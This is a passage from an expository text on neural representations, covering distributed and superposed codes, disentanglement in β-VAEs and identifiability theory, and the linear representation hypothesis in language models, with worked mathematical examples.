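Bengio and colleagues give a more general reason to expect shared units to help. They compare how many regions of the input space a learner can distinguish with a given number of *parameters*, or adjustable constants. Methods such as clustering, nearest neighbour and Gaussian kernel machines in effect use a *one-hot* code, in which exactly one unit is active for each input, and they need parameters or examples in proportion to the number of regions. A distributed code in which k units can be active together can distinguish up to 2^k regions, with parameters only in proportion to the total number of units.

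The 20 binary factors from the discussion of smoothness can be represented with one unit each. Each unit has 21 parameters (20 weights and a constant), so the network needs 420 in total to distinguish all of the million or so combinations. A clustering method that stored a centre for each combination would need about 21 million numbers.

This result is an upper bound. Each unit divides the input space along a flat boundary, and twenty boundaries produce a million regions only if the space has enough dimensions. On a plane, twenty straight lines make at most 211 regions.

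The gain comes from using the same parameters for inputs that are far apart. In a sample of 1,000 random examples, about 500 are red, and any two of these typically differ in about half of the other nineteen factors. All the red examples help to set the 21 parameters of a unit for "red", whereas a nearest-neighbour method uses each one only for inputs close to it. Once each unit has learned its own factor, the network gives the right pattern for new combinations, however far they are from any training example.

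The number of regions does not show that the network can label them arbitrarily. A million independent labels would require a million independent choices, and the network has only 420 parameters. Parity is one example of this limit. The twenty units give every combination its own pattern, but no weighted sum of them can separate odd combinations from even ones. The number of available patterns also does not show that the code has useful structure. Randomly assigning distinct on/off patterns to the million combinations would also take only twenty units, but the random patterns would have no unit for "red" and nothing that distant red inputs reliably share.

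### Two meanings of "distributed"

Spratling (2005), in *Local versus distributed*, complained that the two terms describe neural codes poorly and invite misunderstanding. Olah uses the coloured shapes to distinguish two ideas behind the word "distributed". In *composition*, separate features combine to represent an item, as in the colour-and-shape code, which uses eight units for sixteen images. In *superposition*, patterns overlap to save units. The dense code is the extreme case, with only four units. The pair code has sixteen units and uses neither composition nor superposition.

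Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for the same resource, so the sixteen-, eight- and four-unit codes don't fall along a single scale from local to distributed. A set of m on/off units has 2^m patterns. It can represent at most m features that occur in any combination, because n such features need 2^n patterns. It can represent 2^m items if they never occur together, but a later layer then generally needs a nonlinear step to recover them.

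The coloured shapes fall between these extremes. Eight freely combining features would have 2⁸ = 256 patterns and need eight on/off units. But each image has exactly one colour and one shape, so only sixteen combinations occur, and four units are enough to represent them. In general, if only a few features are active at a time, many combinations never occur, so a network can represent the features with fewer units than features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes this case, in which there are far fewer active features than units, far fewer units than features, and far fewer features than patterns of active features. With 1,000 features of which at most three are active, there are about 167 million possible patterns.

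Hinton and colleagues had already calculated a case of this kind in 1986. Let each unit stand for a set of 200 words, let each word activate 100 units, and let each element of meaning occur in 1% of words. The network switches on an element of meaning only if every active unit supports it. The chance that a wrong element passes this test is

(1 − 0.99¹⁹⁹)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁷

so the code works almost perfectly with half as many units as words, even if the meanings are entirely arbitrary. With 400 words in each set the chance rises to 16%, and the code breaks down.

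Olah also mentions a third sense, which he regards as trivial. If someone rotates the eight-dimensional space of the colour-and-shape code, every unit responds to a mixture of colours and shapes, but the distances and angles between images stay the same. The code would then look disordered to someone examining single units, but a weighted sum of the units can still detect "red" as accurately as before.

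Units in real image networks respond to mixtures of features. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, showed 481 people nine images that strongly activated either one unit or one learned direction across many units, and asked which of two further images matched. People chose correctly more often for directions than for units in both networks tested, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. This result alone could reflect either superposition or a simple rotation of the features relative to the units. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns against assuming superposition whenever a unit responds to several features, and asks researchers to specify how often the features occur, what kind of readout is allowed and what the network must compute.

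Superposition and composition can also describe the same activity. In an online post about researchers' assumptions about features, Lucius Bushnaq imagines a language model that represents a thousand animals in a space of fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. One part of the model uses the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants, while another uses furriness to infer who might have an allergy. For the first part, the code is a superposition of a thousand animals, and for the second, it is a composition of fifty attributes. Neither list of features describes both parts simply, and combining them would count everything twice.

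Some readers objected that such a model has no real concept of an elephant, since it could not represent a small, pink, furry elephant without a trunk as an elephant. Bushnaq agreed that an animal in this scheme cannot take arbitrary values for its attributes, but replied that the elephant direction still matters if parts of the model read it specifically. He seems to be right under the definition of a concept used here, which depends on later computation, though an elephant concept that always comes with the usual attributes is less reusable than one that can be separated from them.

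### What one readout can select

A *linear readout* is a unit of the network itself that works like a linear probe. The table shows which questions about the sixteen images can be answered with such a unit. The last row shows how many of the 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible sets of images it can pick out. The dense code's results are for a random assignment of the sixteen patterns to the images.

| Question | Pair code (16 units) | Colour-and-shape code (8 units) | Dense code (4 units) |
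|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a red circle? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is it red? | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Is it red or blue? | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Is it a red circle or a blue square, rather than a red square or a blue circle? | Yes | No | Usually |
| Number of sets it can select | 65,536 | 6,902 | 1,882 |

The "No" in the table follows from arithmetic. In the colour-and-shape code, the scores of a red circle and a blue square add up to red + circle + blue + square, and so do the scores of a red square and a blue circle. The first two therefore cannot both be above a threshold while the other two are both below it. Hinton and colleagues give an equivalent example with letters. If "wig" and "leg" are words but "weg" and "lig" are not, no weighting of individual letters can separate the words from the non-words. They solve this by adding units for the pairs "wi" and "le", which partly restores the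 pair code. A network with another nonlinear layer can compute such units where they are needed.

The dense code usually gives the correct answer here because its random patterns don't depend on colour or shape, so they rarely produce the matching totals that make the colour-and-shape code fail. For the same reason, the dense code rarely has a usable direction for "red".

A unit's contribution also depends on the readout. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) reports that, in vision and language models, the same group of units can promote a factor for one readout and oppose it for another.

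By the number of sets it can select, the pair code is easily the best. It is the worst at reuse. Suppose a readout with all weights at 0 learns that a red circle should score 1, just as the earlier one learned about chimpanzees:

- In the pair code, only the red circle's score changes.
- In the colour-and-shape code, the "red" and "circle" weights each rise to 0.5. A red star now scores 0.5 and a blue star 0. If the readout also learns that the other three circles score 0, the red star rises to 0.8, although no star has appeared in training.
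- In the dense code, let the red circle's pattern be 1100. The first two weights rise to 0.5, so the images with patterns 1110, 1101 and 1111 also score 1, whatever their colour and shape.

The dense code generalises more widely than the pair code, but to the wrong images. Another code can avoid this with the same number of units by using two for colour and two for shape, with red as 11, blue as 10, green as 01 and yellow as 00. A linear readout can then detect each colour and each shape, and one that has learned to detect red among circles needs at most a new threshold to detect it among stars. A linear readout still cannot select "red or yellow", because the patterns 11 and 00 have the same total as 10 and 01. Both four-unit codes share units among all sixteen images, so being distributed does not by itself make "red" reusable. It becomes reusable when one part of the code represents only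 colour, and does so in the same way whatever the shape. Composition provides this separation.

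## Separating the factors behind the data

The colour-and-shape code separates colour from shape because its designer knew about both in advance. A network receives only images and has to learn the separation from them. Researchers who hope it can do so usually think of the data as generated in two steps. First, each factor of variation, such as an object's shape, colour and position, takes a value. Then the world, or a graphics program, produces an image from those values. A few factors may account for thousands of pixels, so a network that recovered them would have a short description of every image.

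A representation is *disentangled* if changing one factor changes only the part of the code that represents it, as in the colour-and-shape code. A representation is instead *invariant* to colour if repainting an object leaves the whole code unchanged. Invariance to colour helps a network that only names shapes, but it prevents later layers from sorting the objects by colour. In a disentangled code, repainting the object changes only the colour part. Ideally, the code keeps all the information in the image, whatever the task.

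### The β-VAE

The β-VAE, which Higgins, Matthey and colleagues introduced in *β-VAE* (2017), tries to find the factors without labels. It is a version of the *variational autoencoder* (VAE), a network that compresses each image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. The first half, the *encoder*, gives two numbers for each unit i of the code, a mean μᵢ and a noise level σᵢ. The network then draws the unit's value at random:

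zᵢ = μᵢ + σᵢεᵢ

Here εᵢ follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The second half, the *decoder*, rebuilds the image from these noisy values. Training minimises

reconstruction error + β · Σᵢ ½(μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²)

The sum is a *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far the encoder's distribution for an image is from independent standard normals. A unit with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image has no penalty, but its output is pure noise and carries no information for the decoder. A unit with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 has a penalty of 2.3, and reducing σ to 0.1 raises the penalty to 3.8. Averaged over all images, the penalty equals the information the code carries about the image plus the mismatch between the overall distribution of codes and independent standard normals.

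Setting β to 1 gives the original VAE, and a larger β puts more weight on both parts. Higgins and colleagues used a β of 250 on photographs of celebrities. When they varied one unit at a time and decoded the results, they found separate units for head angle, emotion and hairstyle. In the original VAE, the unit for head angle also changed the person's emotion, glasses and apparent gender.

Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) argue in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* that noise makes the decoder mix up images whose codes are close together. These mistakes add least to the reconstruction error when the images look alike. The penalty therefore favours a smooth code, but not necessarily one whose units line up with the factors.

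Units align with individual factors because the noise is independent in each unit. Suppose good reconstruction tolerates a noise of only 0.1 in an object's position but 0.5 in its size. If each unit's values have mean 0 and variance 1 overall, its average penalty is −ln σ, where σ is its noise. Giving each factor its own unit then produces a total penalty of −ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 ≈ 3.0. If the two units instead hold equal mixtures of the factors, each unit's noise spreads over both factors, so both units need a noise of 0.1 and the total penalty rises to 4.6. This argument applies only to factors that need different precision. Horizontal and vertical position matter equally to reconstruction, so it doesn't explain why units would follow those axes instead of the diagonals.

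Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, tested how much the independent noise matters. They replaced it with a flexible distribution that allows the noise in different units to be correlated, and left the rest of the β-VAE unchanged. On one common measure of disentanglement, the average score fell from 0.19 to 0.10 for simple white shapes and from 0.53 to 0.18 for coloured three-dimensional scenes. Scores varied widely between seeds, but four other measures fell too.

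A strong penalty can also make a code invariant to some factors instead of separating them. Burgess and colleagues gave a decoder the true factors of simple white shapes and slowly raised the amount of information it could receive. With the least information, the rebuilt images showed only the shape's position. Size appeared next, then the kind of shape, and finally its rotation. A code with too little capacity therefore drops the factors that affect the pixels least, even if a later task needs them. *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE* (2019) proves general results about this trade-off, in which a higher β worsens reconstruction but makes the units more independent.

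### Measuring disentanglement

To score a representation, researchers need data whose true factors they know. Higgins and colleagues fix one factor, such as size, and draw pairs of images that share its value but vary randomly in everything else. They average the absolute difference between the two images' codes over many pairs, and train a linear classifier to identify the fixed factor from that average. In a disentangled code, the units for the fixed factor barely differ within a pair, so the classifier can easily identify that factor.

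Later metrics measure different things. The *mutual information gap* is the difference in information about a factor between the two units that carry the most, as a share of the maximum possible. *Modularity* measures whether each unit depends on at most one factor.

These choices can give the same code opposite scores. In the colour-and-shape code, each unit depends on one factor, so modularity is perfect, and the classifier in the first test can always identify the fixed factor. But the units for red, blue, green and yellow all carry the same amount of information about colour, so the gap between the best and second-best units is 0. The same is true for shape. A code with one four-valued unit for colour and another for shape would score perfectly on all three metrics.

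### Why images alone do not determine the factors

A natural strategy is to look for independent units that allow good reconstruction. Higgins and colleagues warned that independent units need not match the factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) later proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, without further assumptions, the data cannot determine whether units match the factors.

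Two factors are enough to show the core of the proof. Let z₁ be an object's size and z₂ its brightness, on scales that make them independent standard normals, and define

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The probability density of the original pair is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

so it depends only on z₁² + z₂². The cross terms in u² + v² cancel, which leaves u² + v² = z₁² + z₂². Going from one pair to the other is a reflection of the plane, so it leaves areas unchanged as well. The density of the new pair is therefore (1/2π) exp(−(u² + v²)/2), which means that u and v are also independent standard normals.

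The new pair explains the images equally well. Since z₁ = (u + v)/√2 and z₂ = (u − v)/√2, any decoder g that draws images from size and brightness has a twin:

g′(u, v) = g((u + v)/√2, (u − v)/√2)

The twin generates the same images with the same probabilities. But increasing the size by 1 raises both u and v by 0.71, so a network with one unit for u and one for v has entangled size and brightness. Nobody could detect this from the images alone, however many there were, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) note in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Someone who took u and v to be the true factors would likewise regard size and brightness as entangled.

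The general theorem applies to any number d > 1 of independent factors whose distribution has a density. For any such factors, infinitely many invertible functions f map the factors' range onto itself and leave their joint distribution unchanged, while almost everywhere every output of f depends on every factor. The proof constructs f by first turning each factor into a uniform variable, using the factor's cumulative distribution function, and then into a standard normal. It then applies a rotation or reflection that mixes all the coordinates, as in the example, and reverses the first two steps.

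Statisticians knew a similar result from *independent component analysis* (ICA), which tries to recover independent sources from mixtures of them, such as the voices in recordings from several microphones. If each recording is a weighted sum of the voices, recovery is possible as long as at most one source is normally distributed. For example, two uniform sources fill a square evenly. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond whose coordinates are no longer independent, so the rotation can be detected. But a nonlinear function can bend the diamond back into an evenly filled square. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that *nonlinear ICA* therefore has infinitely many solutions without further assumptions.

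The theorem rules out a method that separates the true factors for every possible source of data using the images alone. It doesn't rule out unsupervised disentanglement in particular cases. A network may still arrive at z instead of f(z) because of its design or training. For example, the independent noise in a β-VAE may encourage this. Success requires a learner biased towards one of the solutions, and data whose true factors match that bias. An entangled code still keeps all the information, arranged differently, because f is invertible. The theorem doesn't apply if the learner has information beyond a collection of separate images, or if the twin decoder isn't among the functions available to the learner.

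### The 12,000-model study

Locatello and colleagues also tested how well such biases worked in practice. They compared six methods, all VAEs with an added penalty or limit, on seven data sets of small images with known factors. They trained each method at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds per setting, which produced more than 12,000 models. All the models had the same basic design and a ten-unit code, and the researchers used six metrics to measure disentanglement.

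The choice of method affected the scores less than the penalty strength and the seed combined. On average, it explained 37% of the variation. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the seed. Because of the seed, a model with a bad setting often scored higher than one with a good setting, so disentanglement in these models was not stable under retraining.

The researchers also could not tell a good run from a bad one without labels, because reconstruction error and other quantities that need no labels did not reliably track the scores. Settings that had worked best on one data set did at least as well as a random choice on another in only 59.3% of trials, and in only 54.9% if the metric changed too. Stronger penalties usually made the noisy values zᵢ less correlated but the means μᵢ more correlated, which is a problem because researchers normally use the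 means as the representation.

Locatello and colleagues then tested whether disentanglement reduced the number of labelled examples needed for a later task. They trained classifiers to predict the factors from each representation and compared accuracy after 100 examples with accuracy after 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably need fewer examples. This is weak evidence against disentanglement itself, since the methods did not reliably produce disentangled representations. The 2020 commentary lists later studies that found benefits for fairness, visual reasoning and robotics.

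An extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), covered more than 14,000 models and reached the same main conclusions. It also found that metrics differ systematically, both because they are defined differently and because they estimate the link between factors and units in different ways. All these figures come from pre-2021 VAEs on small images, so they don't show whether other kinds of training separate factors.

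### Labels, time and pairs

Since 1999, much of the research on nonlinear ICA has been a search for assumptions that restore *identifiability*. A representation is identifiable if the data and the assumptions determine it except for specified harmless changes, such as reordering or rescaling the units. The pair u and v is a good test because any adequate assumption must exclude it.

One remedy is to use information about when or where each image arose. Suppose the images come from two stretches of video. In the first, size and brightness both have a variance of 1, and in the second, the variance of size rises to 4. Size and brightness remain independent in the second stretch, but u and v now have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. A learner that requires independent units in both stretches can therefore reject u and v. *Time-contrastive learning* uses segments of time in this way, and the *identifiable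 VAE* uses any observed label, such as location or temperature, that shifts the distribution of the factors.

Ruling out all nonlinear alternatives takes more segments than this example uses. According to Wu (2026), in *Beyond ICA*, both methods need more than 2d segments or labels for d normal factors, so two factors need at least five. Such guarantees also assume the distribution of the data is known exactly. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) examines how many examples a learner needs.

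Wu shows that the labels are not always necessary. In Wu's setting, the factors come from a mixture of several normal distributions, and nobody records which distribution produced which image. The decoder consists of linear pieces, as does any network whose units replace negative sums with zero. A single standard normal is the worst case because every rotation leaves it unchanged, and this symmetry makes u and v possible. Wu therefore requires a mixture that no *affine* map (a linear map plus a shift) turns into itself. Two distributions are generally enough.

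With further conditions on how the pieces of the decoder meet, the data determine the decoder up to one affine map. This still doesn't exclude u and v, because they are linear mixtures of z₁ and z₂. The factors must also be independent within each of the mixed distributions to reduce the ambiguity to reordering, rescaling and shifting. Wu presents the result as exchanging one set of assumptions for another, not as improving on every earlier theorem.

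Paired images can also help separate the factors. If two video frames differ only in the object's size, the code (z₁, z₂) changes in one unit and the code (u, v) changes in both. A learner that favors codes in which few units change between paired frames will choose z₁ and z₂, provided that factors often change one at a time. Other methods use two views of the same scene and extract what they share. *Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA under Latent Distributional Priors* (2025) gives a guarantee for a method of this type, but it is again only affine, so separating the factors requires a further assumption.

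### Limits on how factors combine

A learner with only separate, unlabelled images needs an assumption about the factors or the decoder to separate the factors. One possible assumption is that every combination of factor values occurs. Wang and Jordan (2021) published a theorem that relied mainly on this assumption. *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample to the theorem.

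They took two factors that fill a square evenly and twisted the inside of a circle within it. Points on the circle's edge stay where they are, and points further in rotate by a larger angle. Every point keeps its distance from the centre, so the square remains evenly filled and every combination still occurs. But with a circle of radius 0.9, as in their example, points about halfway to the edge make a quarter turn, and there each new unit encodes the other factor. Wang and Jordan later added another assumption to their theorem.

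Simon and colleagues combine the same condition with a restriction on the decoder. They assume that each factor changes the image in its own direction. For a decoder f, this means

(∂f/∂zᵢ) · (∂f/∂zⱼ) = 0 whenever i ≠ j

so small changes in two factors always move the image at right angles in the space of pixels. Gresele and colleagues had introduced this condition in 2021. Simon and colleagues add technical conditions on smoothness and on how the directions vary, and then prove two results. If the factors are independent and at most one is normal, the data determine them up to their order and a separate rescaling of each, which need not be linear. If the factors are dependent, as altitude and temperature are, it is enough that their ranges are bounded and every combination can occur.

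Their results are compatible with the impossibility theorem, although they present them as a direct challenge to it. Suppose size and brightness change the image in perpendicular directions with strengths s₁ and s₂. The dot product of the effects of u and v is then (s₁² − s₂²)/2. With strengths of 3 and 1, it is 4, not 0, so the twin decoder violates the assumption and the learner can reject it. Locatello and colleagues proved that the twin still draws exactly the same images, so only the assumption excludes it. With equal strengths, the dot product is 0 and both decoders satisfy the condition. Simon and colleagues exclude this case by allowing at most one normal factor.

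The new results therefore rely on both a bias in the learner and a matching condition on the data, as the impossibility theorem requires. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) and *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) also try to separate the factors by making assumptions about how they act on the data.

Simon and colleagues tested the bias by training 720 networks on artificial data with three, six or nine factors, generated so that the assumptions held. Networks with and without a penalty for non-perpendicular effects fitted the data about equally well. Those without the penalty failed to recover the factors, while those with it often recovered them almost perfectly, even when the factors were dependent. The results support the mathematics, but they do not show that the factors in natural images have perpendicular effects. Simon and colleagues treat perpendicular effects as part of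 the definition of a meaningful concept, not as a property to check in each data set. Enforcing this condition efficiently on high-dimensional data remains an open problem.

More than one description of the same images can satisfy the condition. For example, a bright horizontal bar with slightly blurred ends on a dark background can be described by the positions of its two ends or by its centre and width. The two end positions affect different pixels, so their effects are perpendicular. The effects of centre and width are also perpendicular. Moving the bar to the right brightens pixels at the right end and darkens them at the left, while widening it brightens both ends, so the products of the pixel changes cancel when added. Apart from scale, centre and width are the sum and difference of the two end positions, just as u and v are the sum and difference of size and brightness.

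The factors a learner can identify then depend partly on which combinations appear in the collected images. If the images include every centre with every width, some combinations of end positions never appear, and the theorem gives centre and width as the factors. If the two ends vary freely within separate ranges, it gives the end positions.

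## Why many concepts appear as directions

The code (u, v) mixes size and brightness, but it still has a direction for size because enlarging an object by a given amount always moves the code by the same vector, regardless of the object's brightness. So when a theorem identifies the factors only up to a linear mixture, each factor still has its own direction, though not its own unit.

### From word analogies to three claims

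*Word embeddings* give each word one fixed vector, learned from the words that occur near it. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues reported that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". The step from "man" to "woman" is therefore about the same as the step from "king" to "queen", and it can serve as a direction for gender.

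The *linear representation hypothesis* extends this idea to concepts inside large language models. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separated three versions of it:

- *Difference vector:* pairs that differ only in one concept always differ in the same direction.
- *Linear readout:* a weighted sum of the activations gives the log-odds of the concept, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability.
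- *Steering:* adding a fixed vector to the activations changes one concept in the output and leaves the others alone.

To see when these agree, we need the last step of a language model. The model turns the text so far, the context x, into a vector λ(x). It also has a vector γ(y) for each *token* y, a word or piece of a word that could come next. The probability of a token is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), so the ratio of two probabilities depends only on a difference of token vectors:

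log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

If all pairs of female and male words differ in the same direction, that direction is automatically a linear readout of gender from the context. A probe fitted on examples may find a different direction. For instance, if French text were mostly about men, the probe could learn to treat French as evidence for "male".

Steering adds a vector to the representation of a context, so the relevant differences are between contexts such as "She is the monarch of England" and "He is the monarch of England". Park and colleagues prove that if the differences between such pairs share a direction, adding it raises the odds of female words without changing concepts that can vary independently of gender, such as whether a word is French or English. Each concept therefore has one direction among tokens and another among contexts, and the two need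 not be the same.

### The same predictions with different angles

The predictions depend on the two sets of vectors only through their dot products. If an invertible matrix A transforms every context vector and its inverse transpose transforms every token vector, nothing changes in the output:

(Aλ)·(A⁻ᵀγ) = λᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀγ = λ·γ

In an example with four tokens in two dimensions, the second network replaces each context vector (a, b) with (a, b − a) and each token vector (p, q) with (p + q, q).

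| | First network | Second network | Score in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| queen | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 |
| roi | (0, 2) | (2, 2) | −2 |
| reine | (2, 2) | (4, 2) | 0 |
| the context | (1, −1) | (1, −2) | |

Both networks give "queen" a probability of 78%, and their probabilities match in every other context because a(p + q) + (b − a)q = ap + bq. In both, the step from "king" to "queen" equals the step from "roi" to "reine". But the directions for gender and language are at right angles in the first network and at 45 degrees in the second.

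The two networks also respond differently to steering. In the first, adding (1, 0) to a context makes female words more likely without affecting the language. In the second, (1, 0) still points along the gender difference between tokens, but adding it also multiplies the odds of "roi" over "king" by e², about 7.4. Adding (1, −1) changes only gender in this network.

A model's predictions do not determine whether two concepts are orthogonal. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) note that applying an arbitrary invertible matrix keeps parallel lines parallel and preserves the dimension of subspaces, but can change angles and lengths. They conclude that the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which transformations they allow. They accept that the angles in a particular trained network are facts about that network, but ask for evidence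 that the angles recur across seeds before anyone attributes them to more than that one run.

Park and colleagues instead choose a new measure of angle. Their *causal inner product* makes concepts that can vary independently perpendicular by definition. If such concepts are also uncorrelated across the vocabulary, one suitable choice is

⟨v, w⟩ = vᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ w

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the token vectors. In the second network above, Cov(γ) has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). The new inner product of gender (2, 0) and language (2, 2) is then 0, and Cov(γ)⁻¹ turns the gender difference into (2, −2), which is the correct steering direction. With this inner product the three versions agree, and token pairs are enough to construct both probes and steering vectors.

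Park and colleagues report that the method reflects the meaning of concepts in the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA-2. But it needs pairs of single tokens that differ in one binary concept, and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no such pair. Near-perpendicular directions are also weak evidence by themselves, since the cosine similarity of two random directions in 4,000 dimensions typically has an absolute value of about 0.016.

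### What the predictions do determine

Angles are free, but much else is not. Suppose the vectors have d dimensions. Choose a reference token y₀ and d others, and put the differences γ(yᵢ) − γ(y₀) into the columns of a matrix L. The model's log-odds for these tokens form a list r(x) = Lᵀλ(x). If L is invertible, then

λ(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹ r(x)

and the representation is a linear function of d log-odds. A second network with the same predictions has the same r(x), so if its own L is invertible, its representation is a linear function of the first network's. The requirement that L be invertible is the *diversity condition*. In the example above, the log-odds of "queen" and "roi" against "king" fix the context vector completely.

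Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, extended this result to networks of different sizes and to cases where the diversity condition fails. In these cases, only the parts of the vectors that affect the scores must correspond linearly between networks with identical outputs. For example, if the vectors are three-dimensional and all differences between token vectors lie in a plane, a network could change the component of its context vectors perpendicular to that plane in any way without changing its predictions. A probe may find a pattern in that component that is absent from another network with identical outputs.

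They also show that, within the part of the difference vectors that affects the scores, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" exactly when the log-odds of the two pairs are proportional in every context. Such parallelism is therefore equivalent to a regularity in the model's predictions, and it could also occur with random strings. Under suitable conditions, some linear properties, such as being able to read off the model's answer to "Is the text written in English?", hold either in all networks that make the same predictions or in none of them.

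Real models meet the premise only roughly. Two trained models never produce exactly the same probabilities, and a fixed number of dimensions may be too small to represent the true ones. The formula also gives every token a nonzero probability, even when the resulting sequence never occurs in text.

### From predictions to concepts

So far, the theory relates one network's representation to another's. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, relate it to the concepts behind the text. They assume that hidden concepts c, such as topic or sentiment, generate both the context and the next token. Their main theorem concerns the *posterior* p(c | x), the probability of each combination of concepts given the context:

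λ(x) ≈ A [log p(c = cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b

The square brackets hold one entry for every possible combination of concept values, and A and b are constants (this A has nothing to do with the arbitrary matrix above). Apart from a model trained well enough to know the true probabilities, the result needs four conditions:

- *Diversity.* The token differences span the space, as before.
- *Near-invertibility.* The context and next token together almost determine the concepts. The remaining probability of every combination except the most likely one is ε.
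- *Small shifts between tokens.* For the d + 1 tokens used in L, knowing only which token occurred changes the probabilities of the concepts by an amount that shrinks faster than 1/|log ε|.
- *Coverage.* For a given context, swapping one of these tokens for another changes no log posterior by more than δ.

The approximation becomes accurate as ε and δ approach 0.

For a two-valued concept, A gives a single direction. If a change of context raises the probability of "female" from 10% to 90% and affects nothing else, the log-odds rise from −2.2 to 2.2, and the representation moves by 4.4 times that direction. This accounts for all three versions of the hypothesis: differences between matched contexts are parallel, adding the direction changes the concept's posterior, and a linear probe can recover its log-odds.

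Liu and colleagues tested the last consequence on real models, because nobody can list all the concepts behind real text. They took 27 two-valued concepts from Park and colleagues, and for each one they computed the difference vector and trained a classifier. After rescaling, the dot product of a difference vector with the weights of its own concept's classifier should be near 1, and its dot product with another concept's weights should be smaller. The results were close to this pattern in the Pythia and LLaMA-2 families, and in LLaMA-3 and DeepSeek-R1.

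The test is easier to pass than it looks because the classifiers learned from the same pairs that supplied the difference vectors, and unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions have small dot products anyway. In simulations with known concepts, classification improved as the text contained more information about them, which supports the role of near-invertibility more directly.

Ordinary text probably breaks that condition often, since a context such as "I am a" leaves most concepts open and a speaker's intention may never show in the words. Liu and colleagues allow for such gaps, but the approximation is only guaranteed to be good when they are small. The condition on tokens is also demanding, because a token like "bonjour" almost determines the language by itself, and a model with 4,000 dimensions needs 4,001 tokens that reveal little. Even if the formula holds, 4,000 activations can't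 preserve the whole list of log posteriors for twenty two-valued concepts, which have about a million combinations, and A may erase some distinctions.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, make a similar argument for networks trained to classify images. In one image network, adding the representation of a pink ball to that of an elephant and subtracting that of a ball came close to the representation of a pink elephant. The sum of the representations of a dog photo and a cat photo was also close to the representation of a photo of both animals. They found the same additivity in ten further examples, but not when they added the raw pixels.

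### Co-occurrence and gradient descent

Word embeddings had linear analogies long before large language models, and they learn only from how often pairs of words occur together. This suggests an explanation that needs no theory of next-token prediction. In such a model, the dot product of two word vectors approximates

log [P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))]

which measures how much more often words i and j occur together than they would by chance. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) describes each word by a set of two-valued attributes, such as male or female and royal or common, which together set these frequencies.

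Suppose the attributes make separate contributions to the logarithm, and "he" occurs near male words four times as often as near female words of the same rank. Then the entry for "he" differs by log 4 between "king" and "queen", and also between "man" and "woman". The two differences are equal for every other word too, so the two difference vectors match. This also explains why the analogy still holds when researchers remove the word pairs involved, such as "king" with "queen", from the training text, since thousands of other words still carry the same attributes.

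*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) adds a second cause, the training procedure. Some contexts determine a concept such as gender, making a female word nearly certain and its male counterpart nearly impossible. To push the male word's probability towards 0, training must keep increasing the dot product between the context vector and the difference vector (the female word's vector minus the male word's). Here, gradient descent approaches the direction that separates female contexts from male ones by the widest margin. Every female-male word pair is trained on the same contexts, so all the difference vectors turn towards the same direction.

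The proof covers a simplified part of training in which the context vectors are held fixed. A further theorem shows that the directions for contexts and tokens also align if the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long. Random vectors with many dimensions roughly meet this condition. Gradient descent may therefore be more likely to reach some of the networks that are equivalent under the matrix A than others. This would explain why ordinary angles often seem meaningful even though the predictions do not determine them.

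In simulations with three to seven concepts, difference vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97. The similarity was this high even when the concepts depended on one another at random, which meant the additive argument no longer applied. In LLaMA-2, the difference between French and Spanish contexts aligned better with the matching token direction than with most others, but much less closely than in the simulations.

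These explanations mostly address different questions. The identifiability theorems explain why networks with the same predictions share linear structure, co-occurrence explains where the regularity in the predictions comes from, and gradient descent could explain the angles. But simple word embeddings show the same analogies, so next-token prediction need not recover the posterior over concepts for the analogies to appear.

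### Months on a circle

Some concepts have too many values for one direction to represent. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) shows that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. If month m sits at (cos 30m°, sin 30m°), the step from January to February points the opposite way from the step from July to August. Adding the same vector to every month therefore can't give the next month, but rotating by 30 degrees does, and rotation is a linear operation. A linear probe can also pick out any single month, because each month lies further in its own direction than any other month does.

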